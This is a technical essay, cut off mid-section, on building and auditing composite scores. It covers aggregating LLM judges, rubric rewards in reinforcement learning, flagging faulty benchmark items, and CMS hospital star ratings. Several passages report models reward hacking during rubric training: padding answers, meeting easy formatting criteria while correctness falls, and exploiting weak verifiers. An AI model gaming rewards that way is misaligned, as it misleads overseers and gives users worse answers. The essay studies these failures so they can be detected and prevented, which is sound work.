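An inverted judge tends to disagree with good judges more often than they disagree with each other. In the example, two good judges agree 54.5 per cent of the time, while a good judge and the inverted one agree 45.5 per cent of the time. Over 100 comparisons, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so detecting the difference reliably may take several hundred comparisons.

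Like any check based only on agreement, this pattern can't show which side is inverted. Starting from the majority verdicts assumes the majority is right, which holds only if most of the panel is sound. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when agreement between models is low (kappa below 0.4), but low agreement is also a reason to doubt that the majority is sound.

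A few human labels can determine the direction instead. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to two language-model classifiers, too few for their verdicts alone to identify both error tables. It used 400 human labels to set the starting estimates.

Error tables also work well when a judge ignores the question. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulated a rater that answered A every time. The model estimated that this rater gave the same verdicts whatever the truth, and the uncertainty about the true answers hardly changed.

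### Results with language-model judges

Ahn compared several ways of combining scores, using the 100 random panels of five language-model judges described earlier. The table gives the Spearman correlation with human ratings, first for samples of 50 items and then for the full datasets.

| Method | News summaries | Dialogue responses | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 / 0.543 | 0.715 / 0.703 | 0.441 / 0.434 |
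| Median | 0.524 / 0.548 | 0.683 / 0.669 | 0.430 / 0.427 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 / 0.558 | 0.718 / 0.705 | 0.439 / 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 / 0.561 | 0.702 / 0.717 | 0.420 / 0.438 |
| Ahn's method | 0.545 / 0.568 | 0.728 / 0.729 | 0.450 / 0.439 |

Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain mean on all three datasets when it had only 50 items, but better on all three when it had all the items. On a five-point scale it estimates 20 probabilities for each judge, because it doesn't use the fact that a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1. Ahn's method uses the order of the scale and needs only five numbers per judge. But it assumes that no judge is inverted, so a developer who suspects an inverted judge and has plenty of items may still prefer Dawid–Skene.

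The trimmed mean did nearly as well as Dawid–Skene on summaries and translations, even though it requires no estimation. The median did clearly worse than the mean on dialogue responses, probably because people and judges rated some qualities of the responses on scales of only two or three points, where medians produce many ties.

Dawid–Skene also assumes that the judges' errors are independent once the true answer is known. Suppose three of five judges are copies of one model that is right 65 per cent of the time, while the other two are independent and right 75 per cent of the time. The copies always form the majority, so the method estimates that they are almost perfect. It then gives their wrong answer with near certainty in 35 per cent of comparisons, while either of the other judges alone would be wrong in only 25 per cent.

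*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that this problem can persist however many judges there are, even if each one is better than chance. The paper's alternative also estimates how the judges' votes depend on one another. In tests with six judges, it was more accurate than the classical methods.

Kohli's results suggest that the problem matters in practice. Dawid–Skene scored 70.7 per cent on MNLI, below the 72.0 per cent scored by a simple majority vote. It gained 0.8 points on AlphaNLI and nothing on the other two tests. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy never gained more than 0.2 points. But this was a weak test of weighting, because the judges' accuracy on MNLI ranged only from 64 to 72 per cent, which made their weights almost equal.

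*CARE* (2026) tries to separate judges' shared biases from true quality by modelling them, but in Ahn's comparison it did slightly worse than Dawid–Skene on all three full datasets.

### When people disagree about what is better

Methods that estimate judges' errors assume that each comparison has one right answer. The human study in *JudgeProfile* shows why that assumption can fail. Seven people compared pairs of answers, choosing which had more of a given quality, such as directness, and which was better overall. In 21 cases where language-model judges had disagreed, two raters agreed on which answer had more of a quality 92.8 per cent of the time, but on which was better overall only 57.6 per cent. The researchers picked the cases to make the differences easy to see, so these figures don't show how common such disagreements are.

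In one case, a user asks to be reminded in 30 minutes to buy milk. The first answer explains that a language model has no concept of response time and offers help with setting an alarm. The second promises a reminder. All seven people agreed that the first answer was more open about its limitations and the second more direct, but three preferred the first and four the second. The benchmark that supplied the pair labels the first answer as better. A directness score would therefore rank this pair correctly if the target were the majority's preference, but backwards if it were the benchmark's label.

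People and language models can differ in the same way. Seven people compared two answers to a user's pun about stolen lamps, and all of them found one answer funnier and the other more empathetic. Four preferred the empathetic answer and two preferred the funny one, while the language-model judges preferred the funny one by 13 to 8.

Some disagreements among judges are still about facts. When two language-model judges chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9 per cent of the qualities they compared, but on only 64 per cent of comparisons of factual accuracy. The 85.9 per cent figure includes only cases where both judges gave a clear verdict that stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. When the researchers also counted "no clear difference" as a verdict, the judges agreed less on the qualities than on the winner.

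A method such as Dawid–Skene can't distinguish differences in preference from errors. If four people consistently want direct answers and three want candid ones, it may treat the three as unreliable and discount or even reverse their votes. One alternative is to have the panel reproduce the split in human opinion. Li and colleagues found that their 32 judges matched the spread of human labels only about as well as two to four randomly chosen people would.

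Developers can find out which problem they have by asking people to judge directness itself. If people disagree with the evaluator's directness scores, the evaluator needs repair. If they agree with the scores but prefer less direct answers, the evaluator is working, and directness needs a negative weight for those users.

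## Training runs with a composite as the reward

The scorers discussed so far graded existing answers. Developers also use composite scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes answers, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This tests a composite more severely than grading alone, because training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score. An inverted or double-counted dimension therefore changes the answers themselves, whereas in grading it distorts the ranking only as far as the answers happen to differ on it.

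### How formatting can outbid correctness

Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for a correct answer and 1 point each for headings, background facts and a closing summary. The table shows how often a model meets each criterion before and after training.

| Criterion | Points | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 3 | 40% | 30% |
| Headings | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Background facts | 1 | 20% | 100% |
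| Closing summary | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| **Average score out of 6** | | **1.8** | **3.9** |

If the four criteria are independent, this composite correlates at 0.90 with correctness on the answers written before training, so a developer who tested it on those answers would probably be satisfied. But training can raise the score much more through the easy criteria. Raising accuracy from 40 to 50 per cent would add 0.3 points, while always including the three extras would add 2.4. Even if the extras cause mistakes that lower accuracy to 30 per cent, the average score more than doubles.

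Hard questions make the problem worse. Most of the runs below use GRPO or a variant of it, in which the model writes several answers to each question, typically eight. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the model gets a question right only 5 per cent of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in 66 per cent of groups. The scores in those groups differ only because of the extras, so the model learns only formatting from them.

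*RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking as raising an imperfect reward while lowering the true objective as a result. It often starts late in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that, with learned reward models, true quality rises, peaks and then declines as training continues.

### Training with RRD

Shen and colleagues used RRD, their method of splitting and filtering criteria, to train two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models trained on 4,000 real user requests from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and another OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B, checked the models' answers against them.

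With whitened weights, the reward rose by about 150 to 160 per cent for Qwen and 55 to 60 per cent for Llama. With rival rubrics, it rose by 10 to 20 per cent. These figures are not comparable, because each rise is in a different reward. A gain of 0.2 is a 100 per cent rise on a strict rubric with an average score of 0.2, but a 29 per cent rise on a lenient one with an average of 0.7. A large rise may also mean that the reward was easy to exploit.

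Results on outside benchmarks are more informative. BiGGen Bench covers general open-ended tasks, and HealthBench-Hard contains difficult medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The table gives overall scores as percentages.

| Reward | BiGGen, Qwen | BiGGen, Llama | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | HealthBench-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
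| Judge without a rubric | 78.5 | 66.3 | 57.0 | 44.1 |
| Criteria written with sample answers | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
| RRD, weights chosen by the model | 80.6 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 48.5 |
| RRD, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

RRD with whitened weights scored highest in every column, but its lead over ordinary machine-written criteria was only 2 to 4 points, much less than the reward curves suggest. Whitening accounted for 1.5 to 2.5 of those points. Shen and colleagues report one score per method with no margin of error, so the smaller differences may be chance.

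An overall score can also hide a loss in one area. Training Llama with ordinary machine-written criteria barely changed its BiGGen score, from 67.0 to 66.9, but lowered its safety score from 70.1 to 61.0. With RRD and whitened weights, the safety score was 70.9.

### Training with ICW

Yang and colleagues tested weights more cleanly, because every method in their training runs used the same criteria. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the criteria for WildChat requests, and GPT-4.1-mini checked the answers. The next table compares equal weights, RRD's whitened weights and ICW's weights, which come from pairwise comparisons of the criteria's importance. The AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard figures are percentage win rates against a fixed opponent, adjusted for answer length on AlpacaEval and for style on Arena-Hard.

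| Model and benchmark | Untrained | Equal weights | Whitened weights | ICW weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, BiGGen Bench | 59.2 | 61.5 | 64.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 16.7 | 19.1 | 20.4 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Arena-Hard | 27.6 | 28.6 | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BiGGen Bench | 69.0 | 71.8 | 72.5 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.0 | 58.1 |
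| Qwen3-4B, BiGGen Bench | 76.8 | 77.7 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 42.1 | 43.7 | 45.8 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 72.3 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 |

Equal weights improved all three models on all three benchmarks, but gave only about half of ICW's gain. So a composite can be a useful reward without good weights, provided that most of its criteria correlate positively with quality. The headline gain of 40.87 per cent is again relative, and refers to the rise from 16.7 to 23.5 on AlpacaEval.

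Longer answers explain part of the improvement. With equal weights, the 7B model's unadjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 12.5 points, but its length-adjusted win rate rose by only 3.8. With ICW weights, the gains were 15.0 and 7.6 points, so a larger share of the improvement remained after adjusting for length.

GPT-4.1 set the ICW weights and also judged all three benchmarks. A model trained with GPT-4.1's weights should score well when GPT-4.1 is the judge, so the table may overstate ICW's benefit. Whitened weights don't have this advantage, because they depend only on correlations between criteria. They still beat equal weights in eight of the nine rows, which suggests that part of the benefit of better weights is real.

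### When answers meet more criteria and get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) looked for hacking directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions and graded the results with a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

Some of the hacking exploited the verifier used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39 per cent of newly credited criteria early in training and 65 per cent by the end. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part requirement. The trained model's HealthBench score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 per cent at step 200, then slipped to 27.7 per cent by step 450 while the training reward kept rising. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as verifier, the panel rejected only 15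 to 21 per cent of newly credited criteria, and the HealthBench score reached 31.6 per cent.

A better verifier can't correct a poor rubric, though. In the medical run with the strong verifier, three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they compared answers without it. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

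| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| **Overall** | **4.91** | **3.89** |

The rubrics put 90 per cent of their weight on things an answer should contain and only 9 per cent on things it should avoid. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Among answers to the same question, those that met more of the "contain" criteria also made more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed. The trained model apparently made more mistakes because it made more claims.

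The 78.4 per cent figure probably overstates the preference for the untrained model. The judges had no rubric, but they were instructed to rate conciseness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer.

The experiment also weakens the outside evidence for RRD. About 76 per cent of the weight in HealthBench is on things an answer should contain, so the benchmark also rewards padding. Mahmoud's trained model gained 10 points on HealthBench while its overall rating from the judges fell. RRD's largest gains on HealthBench-Hard with Qwen were 16.0 points for following instructions and 12.5 for completeness. RRD's answers may well have improved, but a higher HealthBench score alone can't rule out padding.

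### When easy criteria make up for a missed one

When the reward is a weighted sum, a model can fail the most important criterion and make up the points on others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examined this in medical training with Qwen3-4B. Ordinary rubric training raised the model's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of doctors' criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

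The researchers could see the problem before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Cutting the trained answers by 42 per cent did not change their score on the doctors' criteria, so length was not the main cause. Grouping helped, because when a group of criteria earns points only if the answer meets all of them, an answer can't make up for one failure with easier successes in the same group. If all four criteria in the earlier example were in one group, a wrong answer would earn nothing, however well formatted it was.

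Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss. The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a condition that cancels the group's points, such as a delay in urgent care. A model trained with it scored 35.0 on HealthBench and 36.8 on the doctors' criteria. Both scores are better than those from the ordinary sum, but the second is still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

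Grouping requires criteria that good answers are more likely to pass than bad ones. If a group contains an inverted criterion, a good answer that fails it loses the points for the whole group, so the criterion could do more harm than it would in a sum.

Training the model to imitate a set of existing answers is a serious alternative to using the composite as a reward. The resulting model did as well as ProRubric on HealthBench and scored higher than the untrained model on the doctors' criteria. However, accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 59.5 per cent, whereas ProRubric kept accuracy at 65.1.

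The collapse was also limited to certain subjects. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66 per cent of comparisons and another in 94 per cent, but both almost always preferred the trained model on writing tasks. A medical answer often depends on one decision, while a piece of writing can improve in many small ways. This difference between subjects may be why the runs on general WildChat requests look so much better.

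### Scoring length separately from quality

Developers were trying to keep length out of the reward before rubrics became common. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had people at NVIDIA's data supplier rate 21,362 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained reward models, including one built on NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, to predict all five ratings. A reward model that learns only which of two answers people prefer may treat length as a sign of quality. Predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality.

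For training, Wang and colleagues combined three of the ratings into one reward:

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

This formula gives verbosity and complexity no weight. The team chose the weights that best separated good answers from bad ones on the benchmark RewardBench, so accuracy on RewardBench isn't an independent test of the weights.

A negative weight on verbosity could be justified. In these ratings, helpfulness correlated at 0.060 with verbosity and at 0.943 with correctness. If helpfulness is the target and correctness the existing score, the rule ρ > rc implies a negative weight for verbosity whenever its correlation with correctness exceeds 0.064. That seems likely, since the raters counted completeness as part of correctness and complete answers tend to be longer. Verbosity would then be a suppressor, like brevity in the earlier worked cases but with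 the sign reversed.

But the right weight depends on the answers. In the team's previous dataset, where answers were a third as long, verbosity correlated at 0.256 with helpfulness. A fixed weight is also risky in training, because it keeps rewarding longer answers if positive or shorter ones if negative, while readers usually want a length in between. Wang and colleagues' method, SteerLM, avoids this by training a model to write at a requested level. Requesting 2 out of 4 for both verbosity and complexity gave better answers than requesting 4.

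When Wang and colleagues used the three-part reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, average answer length barely changed, from 1,514 to 1,497 characters. The MT-Bench score rose from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10, but the score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, fell from 60.3 to 56.3 per cent. They suspect the fall occurred because the training data contained too few multiple-choice questions. The run lasted only 64 steps and included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so it is weak evidence of how the reward would hold up under longer training.

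ODIN, another method from 2024, separates out the part of a reward that depends on length. *Rubric Dropout* notes that earlier remedies of this kind require extra reward models, and proposes scoring a random subset of the criteria at each step instead. Changing the subset makes it harder for a model to learn a trick that satisfies one fixed list. It doesn't correct an inverted criterion, which still moves the reward in the wrong direction whenever it is sampled.

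Other recent methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* looks for answers that exploit a rubric and repairs the rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) adapts the criteria as the model's answers change. *MetaRubric* also tests the judge by deleting the passage of an answer that supposedly earned a point. Sometimes the judge still awards the point, and one false award can determine whether training encourages or discourages the answer.

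### When models grade the trained models

Language models did the final grading for most of these results, and they may share the errors of the model that supplied the reward. In the ByteDance-linked medical experiment with ProRubric's baseline, a judge from the same family as the training judge found a smaller loss than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, so a developer who used only that judge would have underestimated the damage. The share of the doctors' criteria on which the related judge passed an answer and DeepSeek failed it rose from about a quarter before training to nearly half afterward.

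Even an unrelated panel may share errors with the verifier. In Mahmoud's medical data, each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 per cent of verdicts. Against doctors' verdicts, the same models scored only about 80 on macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies passes and failures. The two measures are not directly comparable, and doctors disagree with each other about as much. But the weak and strong verifiers were also much closer together when scored against doctors' verdicts (76.3 and 80.2) than when scored on agreement with the panel (82.9 and 92.1 per cent).

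Scores from different graders may not be comparable. Shen and colleagues report 55.9 per cent for untrained Qwen3-4B on the hard part of HealthBench, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports about 26 per cent for the same model on the full benchmark. A more lenient grader, a different scoring rule or different model settings could each explain part of the gap.

Human comparisons are rarer. Experts in Goel and colleagues' study clearly preferred research plans that the model wrote after rubric training. This is better evidence that a composite reward can improve answers than any of the benchmark gains above, though it covers only one field.

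## Audits of scorers in use: benchmarks and hospital ratings

Records from a scorer in regular use can reveal faulty dimensions without a new experiment. If many models have been scored on the same benchmark, anyone with the results can look for criteria that strong models fail and weak models pass. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) removed more than a third of a rubric's criteria this way.

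Prosa is a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 wrote about 13 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, 12,920 in all, after reading answers from three strong models. Sixteen models then answered, and three judges from different model families (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4) checked every answer against the criteria. A model's score is the percentage of all criteria that it passes.

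### Prosa's five filters

| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Criteria that all 16 models pass |
| Impossible | Criteria that all 16 models fail |
| Misaligned | Criteria that the two top-scoring models fail and the bottom one passes |
| Unstable | Criteria whose verdict changes over three repeated evaluations of one model |
| Empty question | Questions that have no criteria left |

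The trivial, impossible and misaligned filters apply only when at least two of the three judges agree. The misaligned filter resembles RRD's, but it uses the benchmark's own ranking instead of a weak model chosen in advance.

Together the filters removed 4,512 criteria, or 34.9 per cent, and 19 whole questions. Malaquias Junior and colleagues don't report how many criteria each filter removed, but their totals give a rough idea. Before filtering, the top model led the bottom one by 33.3 points, or about 4,300 criteria. Afterwards it led by 48.9 points on a shorter list, or about 4,110 criteria. The removed criteria had therefore contributed only about 190 to the lead. The judges had also been unanimous on about 95 per cent of the verdicts on those criteria, compared with 84 per cent on the rest. This suggests that most of the removed criteria were probably trivial or impossible rather than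 inverted.

The next table shows how filtering affected the results. "Identical ranks" is the number of models that the two judges who differed most ranked the same.

| Scoring method | Identical ranks | Unanimous verdicts | Average gap between neighbouring models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall grade per answer | 7 of 16 | | 2.24 |
| All criteria | 14 of 16 | 87.6% | 2.22 |
| Filtered criteria | 16 of 16 | 83.8% | 3.26 |

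Switching from overall grades to yes-or-no criteria produced most of the improvement in the judges' agreement on ranks. With overall grades, Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro, from the same model family, first, while the other two judges ranked GPT-5.2 first. With yes-or-no criteria, all three ranked GPT-5.2 first.

The 47 per cent increase in the gap between models is mostly arithmetic, because removing a criterion that every model passes spreads the scores out without changing the order. If all 4,512 removed criteria had been like this, the gap would have grown by 54 per cent. Only the filters for misaligned and unstable criteria could have changed the ranking much, and they made the judges agree on the last two of the 16 places.

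### How reliable is the misaligned filter?

The misaligned filter relies on one answer from each of three models, so chance has a large effect. Suppose each top model has an even chance of passing a sound but difficult criterion, and the bottom model passes it 20 per cent of the time. The filter will remove that criterion in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5 per cent of cases. If the top models each pass an inverted criterion 30 per cent of the time and the bottom model passes it 70 per cent of the time, the filter will remove it in only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34 per cent of cases. If 50 of 1,000 criteria were inverted and the rest were sound but difficult, the filter would remove about 17 inverted criteria and 48 sound ones.

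The filter is also circular, because it uses the current ranking as the standard for removing the criteria that most clearly contradict that ranking. This tends to increase the lead of the models already ahead. Like RRD's filter, it may also discard something the user wanted, such as a length limit, because the strongest models did not meet it.

An outside reference, such as human ratings, could show whether the filtered ranking is better, but Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Agreement among the three judges is a poor substitute because they all apply the same list of criteria. GPT-5.2 wrote that list and supplied one of the answers it was based on, then came first with a score of 88.6, nearly four points ahead of the next model. It may be the best of the 16 models, but the judges would also agree if the criteria favoured the way it tends to answer.

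### Item discrimination

A better check would use the results of every model, and test makers have long had one. *Item response theory* is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test takers and the properties of the questions, or items, at the same time. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, use a common version in which the probability of passing an item is

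1 / (1 + e^(−γ(θ − β)))

Here θ is the test taker's ability and β is the item's difficulty, the ability needed for an even chance of passing. The *discrimination*, γ, measures how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the difficulty has an 88 per cent chance of passing and a model one unit below it has a 12 per cent chance. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62 and 38 per cent. With a discrimination of −1, they are 27 and 73 per cent, so the more able model passes less often.

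A criterion's difficulty and its discrimination are separate properties. Schmidt and colleagues applied five yes-or-no criteria to search results, treating the documents as test takers. The hardest criterion, whether a document covers its topic in depth, also separated good documents from bad ones least sharply. Their model allows only positive discrimination, which suits their purpose but would hide an inverted criterion, one that better documents are less likely to meet. An auditor therefore has to allow negative discrimination values as well.

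Questionnaire makers use a simpler measure of discrimination, the corrected item-total correlation. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calculates it for MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. One question had a correlation of 0.84. Two others had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on them.

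This check relies on most items being sound, which is more likely in a benchmark with hundreds of questions than in a composite of three dimensions.

It also needs many models. An item with a true correlation of 0.2 would show a negative correlation about a fifth of the time with 16 independent models, but only about 3 per cent of the time with 80. Real models provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because many have similar training data and make similar mistakes.

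### Checking flagged questions by hand

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used such signals to audit nine benchmarks. Their audit starts from the common practice of reporting a model's average score. If that average captures all the information the answers contain about a model's ability, the benchmark measures a single ability, and no two questions should correlate negatively. A question that correlates poorly with the others is therefore suspect.

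The team used the results of 40 to 91 models on each benchmark to flag the 50 questions with the lowest average correlations. Reviewers, including two doctors for the medical questions and a native speaker for a Thai exam, then checked those questions for ambiguous wording, wrong answer keys and grading errors. On the benchmark with the highest hit rate, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions (84 per cent).

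We can only judge a hit rate by comparing it with the share of faulty questions overall. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, an earlier review had found faults in 88 of 997 questions, not counting grading errors. When Truong and colleagues included grading errors, about 30 of the first 100 questions were faulty, and 28 of those had grading errors. If other benchmarks have a similar share of faulty questions, picking questions at random would give a hit rate of around 30 per cent.

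Still, the faults are real, and some explain why better models did worse. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars. The grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it penalised models that copied the question's notation. A question in the safety benchmark AIR-Bench uses "bird" as slang for a woman, and models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored higher. In the Thai exam, the software that read the scanned pages misread a seven as a three, which left a question without a correct option.

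Such errors can change rankings substantially. DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second among the models tested after the earlier review's corrections to GSM8K.

*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compared many signals on questions that earlier reviews had labelled sound or faulty. The table gives the probability that a signal ranks a random faulty question as more suspicious than a random sound one. Guessing would give 0.5.

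| Signal | School mathematics (MMLU) | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Tests taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rising curve between pairs of items | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Correlation with the other items' total | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| Discrimination from item response theory | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |
| Mutual information with the total | 0.576 | 0.553 | 0.597 | 0.590 |

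The signal in the top row uses isotonic regression to measure how well each item's results predict the results of every other item. It did clearly better than the simple correlation on school mathematics and the human tests, but performed almost the same on the other two sets. The simple correlation would be a reasonable place for most developers to start.

Mutual information measures how much one result reveals about another, but not whether they rise together. A question with the wrong answer key can therefore look highly informative. This can't fully explain the poor results in the bottom row, though, because mutual information between pairs of items also doesn't account for direction, yet it scored 0.76 to 0.86.

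*BenchBench* (2026) was less encouraging, mainly because its check was too small. It had six models write benchmark questions and asked two people to review a sample. Models that wrote more items with negative discrimination also tended to write more fatally flawed ones, with a correlation of 0.40. But the 95 per cent interval ran from −0.60 to 1.00, and the reviewers found only five flawed items among 146.

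### When the flagged item is worth keeping

A question that strong models get wrong may be the most useful one in the benchmark. Suppose 90 of 100 questions test general knowledge, and the other ten leave out a fact needed to answer them, so the correct response is to point out that it's missing. If the models that do best on the 90 also guess most often on the ten, all ten will have negative discrimination, meaning that models with higher overall scores do worse on them. Removing the ten would make the benchmark more consistent but would also eliminate its only test of whether a model says when a question can't be answered.

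Truong and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They show that if a benchmark measures several abilities, sound questions can correlate negatively with each other. Hardy and colleagues warn that their method may flag too many questions on such a test, and recommend applying it to each topic separately.

The risk also exists in real benchmarks. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that the MMLU subjects with the lowest average discrimination were college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, while high school government and politics was among the highest. Pruning MMLU by discrimination alone would therefore remove much of its mathematics but keep its questions on government and politics.

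Test makers sometimes deliberately keep items with low or even negative item-total correlations. *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory* (2025), a physics test for people, kept several after consulting experts. One reason was that an item had worked well in another set of results, and another was that the designers had since rewritten it.

*Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses its flags to choose which questions people should review, without assuming that those questions are defective. This seems right, because even in Truong's most successful audit, eight of the 50 flagged questions had no confirmed fault, and automatic deletion would have discarded them too. A reviewer can see that rejecting "$7.00" is a mistake and that a hard algebra question is not, even though both may look the same in the statistics.

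### Two measures of hospital quality that hardly agree

Hospital ratings raise the same questions and have a longer public record. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the American health insurance programme Medicare, publishes how many of each hospital's patients die or return to hospital within 30 days, as two separate figures adjusted for how ill the patients were. One might expect good hospitals to do well on both.

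*Relationship between hospital readmission and mortality rates* (2013) tested this on Medicare patients discharged between 2005 and 2008.

| Condition | Hospitals | Correlation between death and readmission rates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 4,506 | 0.03 | −0.002 to 0.06 |
| Heart failure | 4,767 | −0.17 | −0.20 to −0.14 |
| Pneumonia | 4,811 | 0.002 | −0.03 to 0.03 |

For heart failure, hospitals with fewer deaths had slightly more readmissions. This may be because hospitals that keep more very ill patients alive also send home more patients who are likely to return. But the two rates shared less than 3 per cent of their variation, and this weak relationship may not have lasted. A later study, *Relationship Between In-Hospital Adverse Events and Hospital Performance*, found a correlation of 0.025 for heart failure across 3,108 hospitals.

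Each measure may capture a different part of quality, so these correlations don't show that either is faulty. But an equal mix of two uncorrelated measures correlates at only 0.71 with each, so a patient who cares mainly about surviving would learn less from the mix than from the death rate alone.

### Stated weights and real influence

In July 2016, CMS began combining dozens of measures to rate hospitals from one to five stars. It sorted the measures into seven groups and gave each group a fixed weight. A group's influence on the rating can differ greatly from its stated weight, because a group has more influence if its scores vary widely or correlate with the other groups' scores.

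YNHHSC/CORE's *Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Period* (2017), by the Yale research centre that worked on the rating for CMS, gives the average difference in each group score between five-star and one-star hospitals in December 2016. Multiplying each difference by the group's weight shows roughly how much each group contributed to the overall gap.

| Group | Stated weight | Difference in group score | Share of the overall gap |
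|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 22% | 1.31 | 12% |
| Safety of care | 22% | 2.70 | 25% |
| Readmission | 22% | 3.37 | 31% |
| Patient experience | 22% | 3.04 | 28% |
| Effectiveness of care | 4% | 0.72 | 1% |
| Timeliness of care | 4% | 1.77 | 3% |
| Use of medical imaging | 4% | 0.10 | 0.2% |

Mortality and readmission had the same stated weight, but readmission contributed more than twice as much to the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated hospitals. Few patients reading the ratings are likely to have guessed this. These contributions are approximate because some hospitals had no score in some groups.

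The imbalance inside the safety group was greater. CMS combined each group's measures with a *latent variable model*, which assumes that one hidden quality drives them all. The model gives each measure a *loading*, which shows how closely it follows that quality. Loadings are higher for measures that correlate with the rest of the group and for those that cover more patients.

YNHHSC/CORE's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Rating on Hospital Compare Public Input Request* (2019) reports that one of the eight safety measures, PSI-90, a composite of ten complication rates, had historically had a loading above 0.90, while none of the others exceeded 0.20. In a standard model with one hidden factor, a measure's weight is proportional to its loading divided by one minus the square of its loading. On that basis, PSI-90 would have had at least three-quarters of the weight in the safety group, or about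 17 per cent of the whole rating, compared with less than 3 per cent under equal weights. CMS's model also took account of patient numbers, so the true figure would have differed between hospitals.

This weight came from the data, not from a decision by CMS, and it could change whenever the data did. In 2018, after CMS had updated PSI-90 and several other measures, hospitals' new safety scores correlated much less than usual with their previous ones. Some hospitals' star ratings changed more than CMS expected, and CMS decided not to publish that July's ratings.

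### Measures with negative loadings

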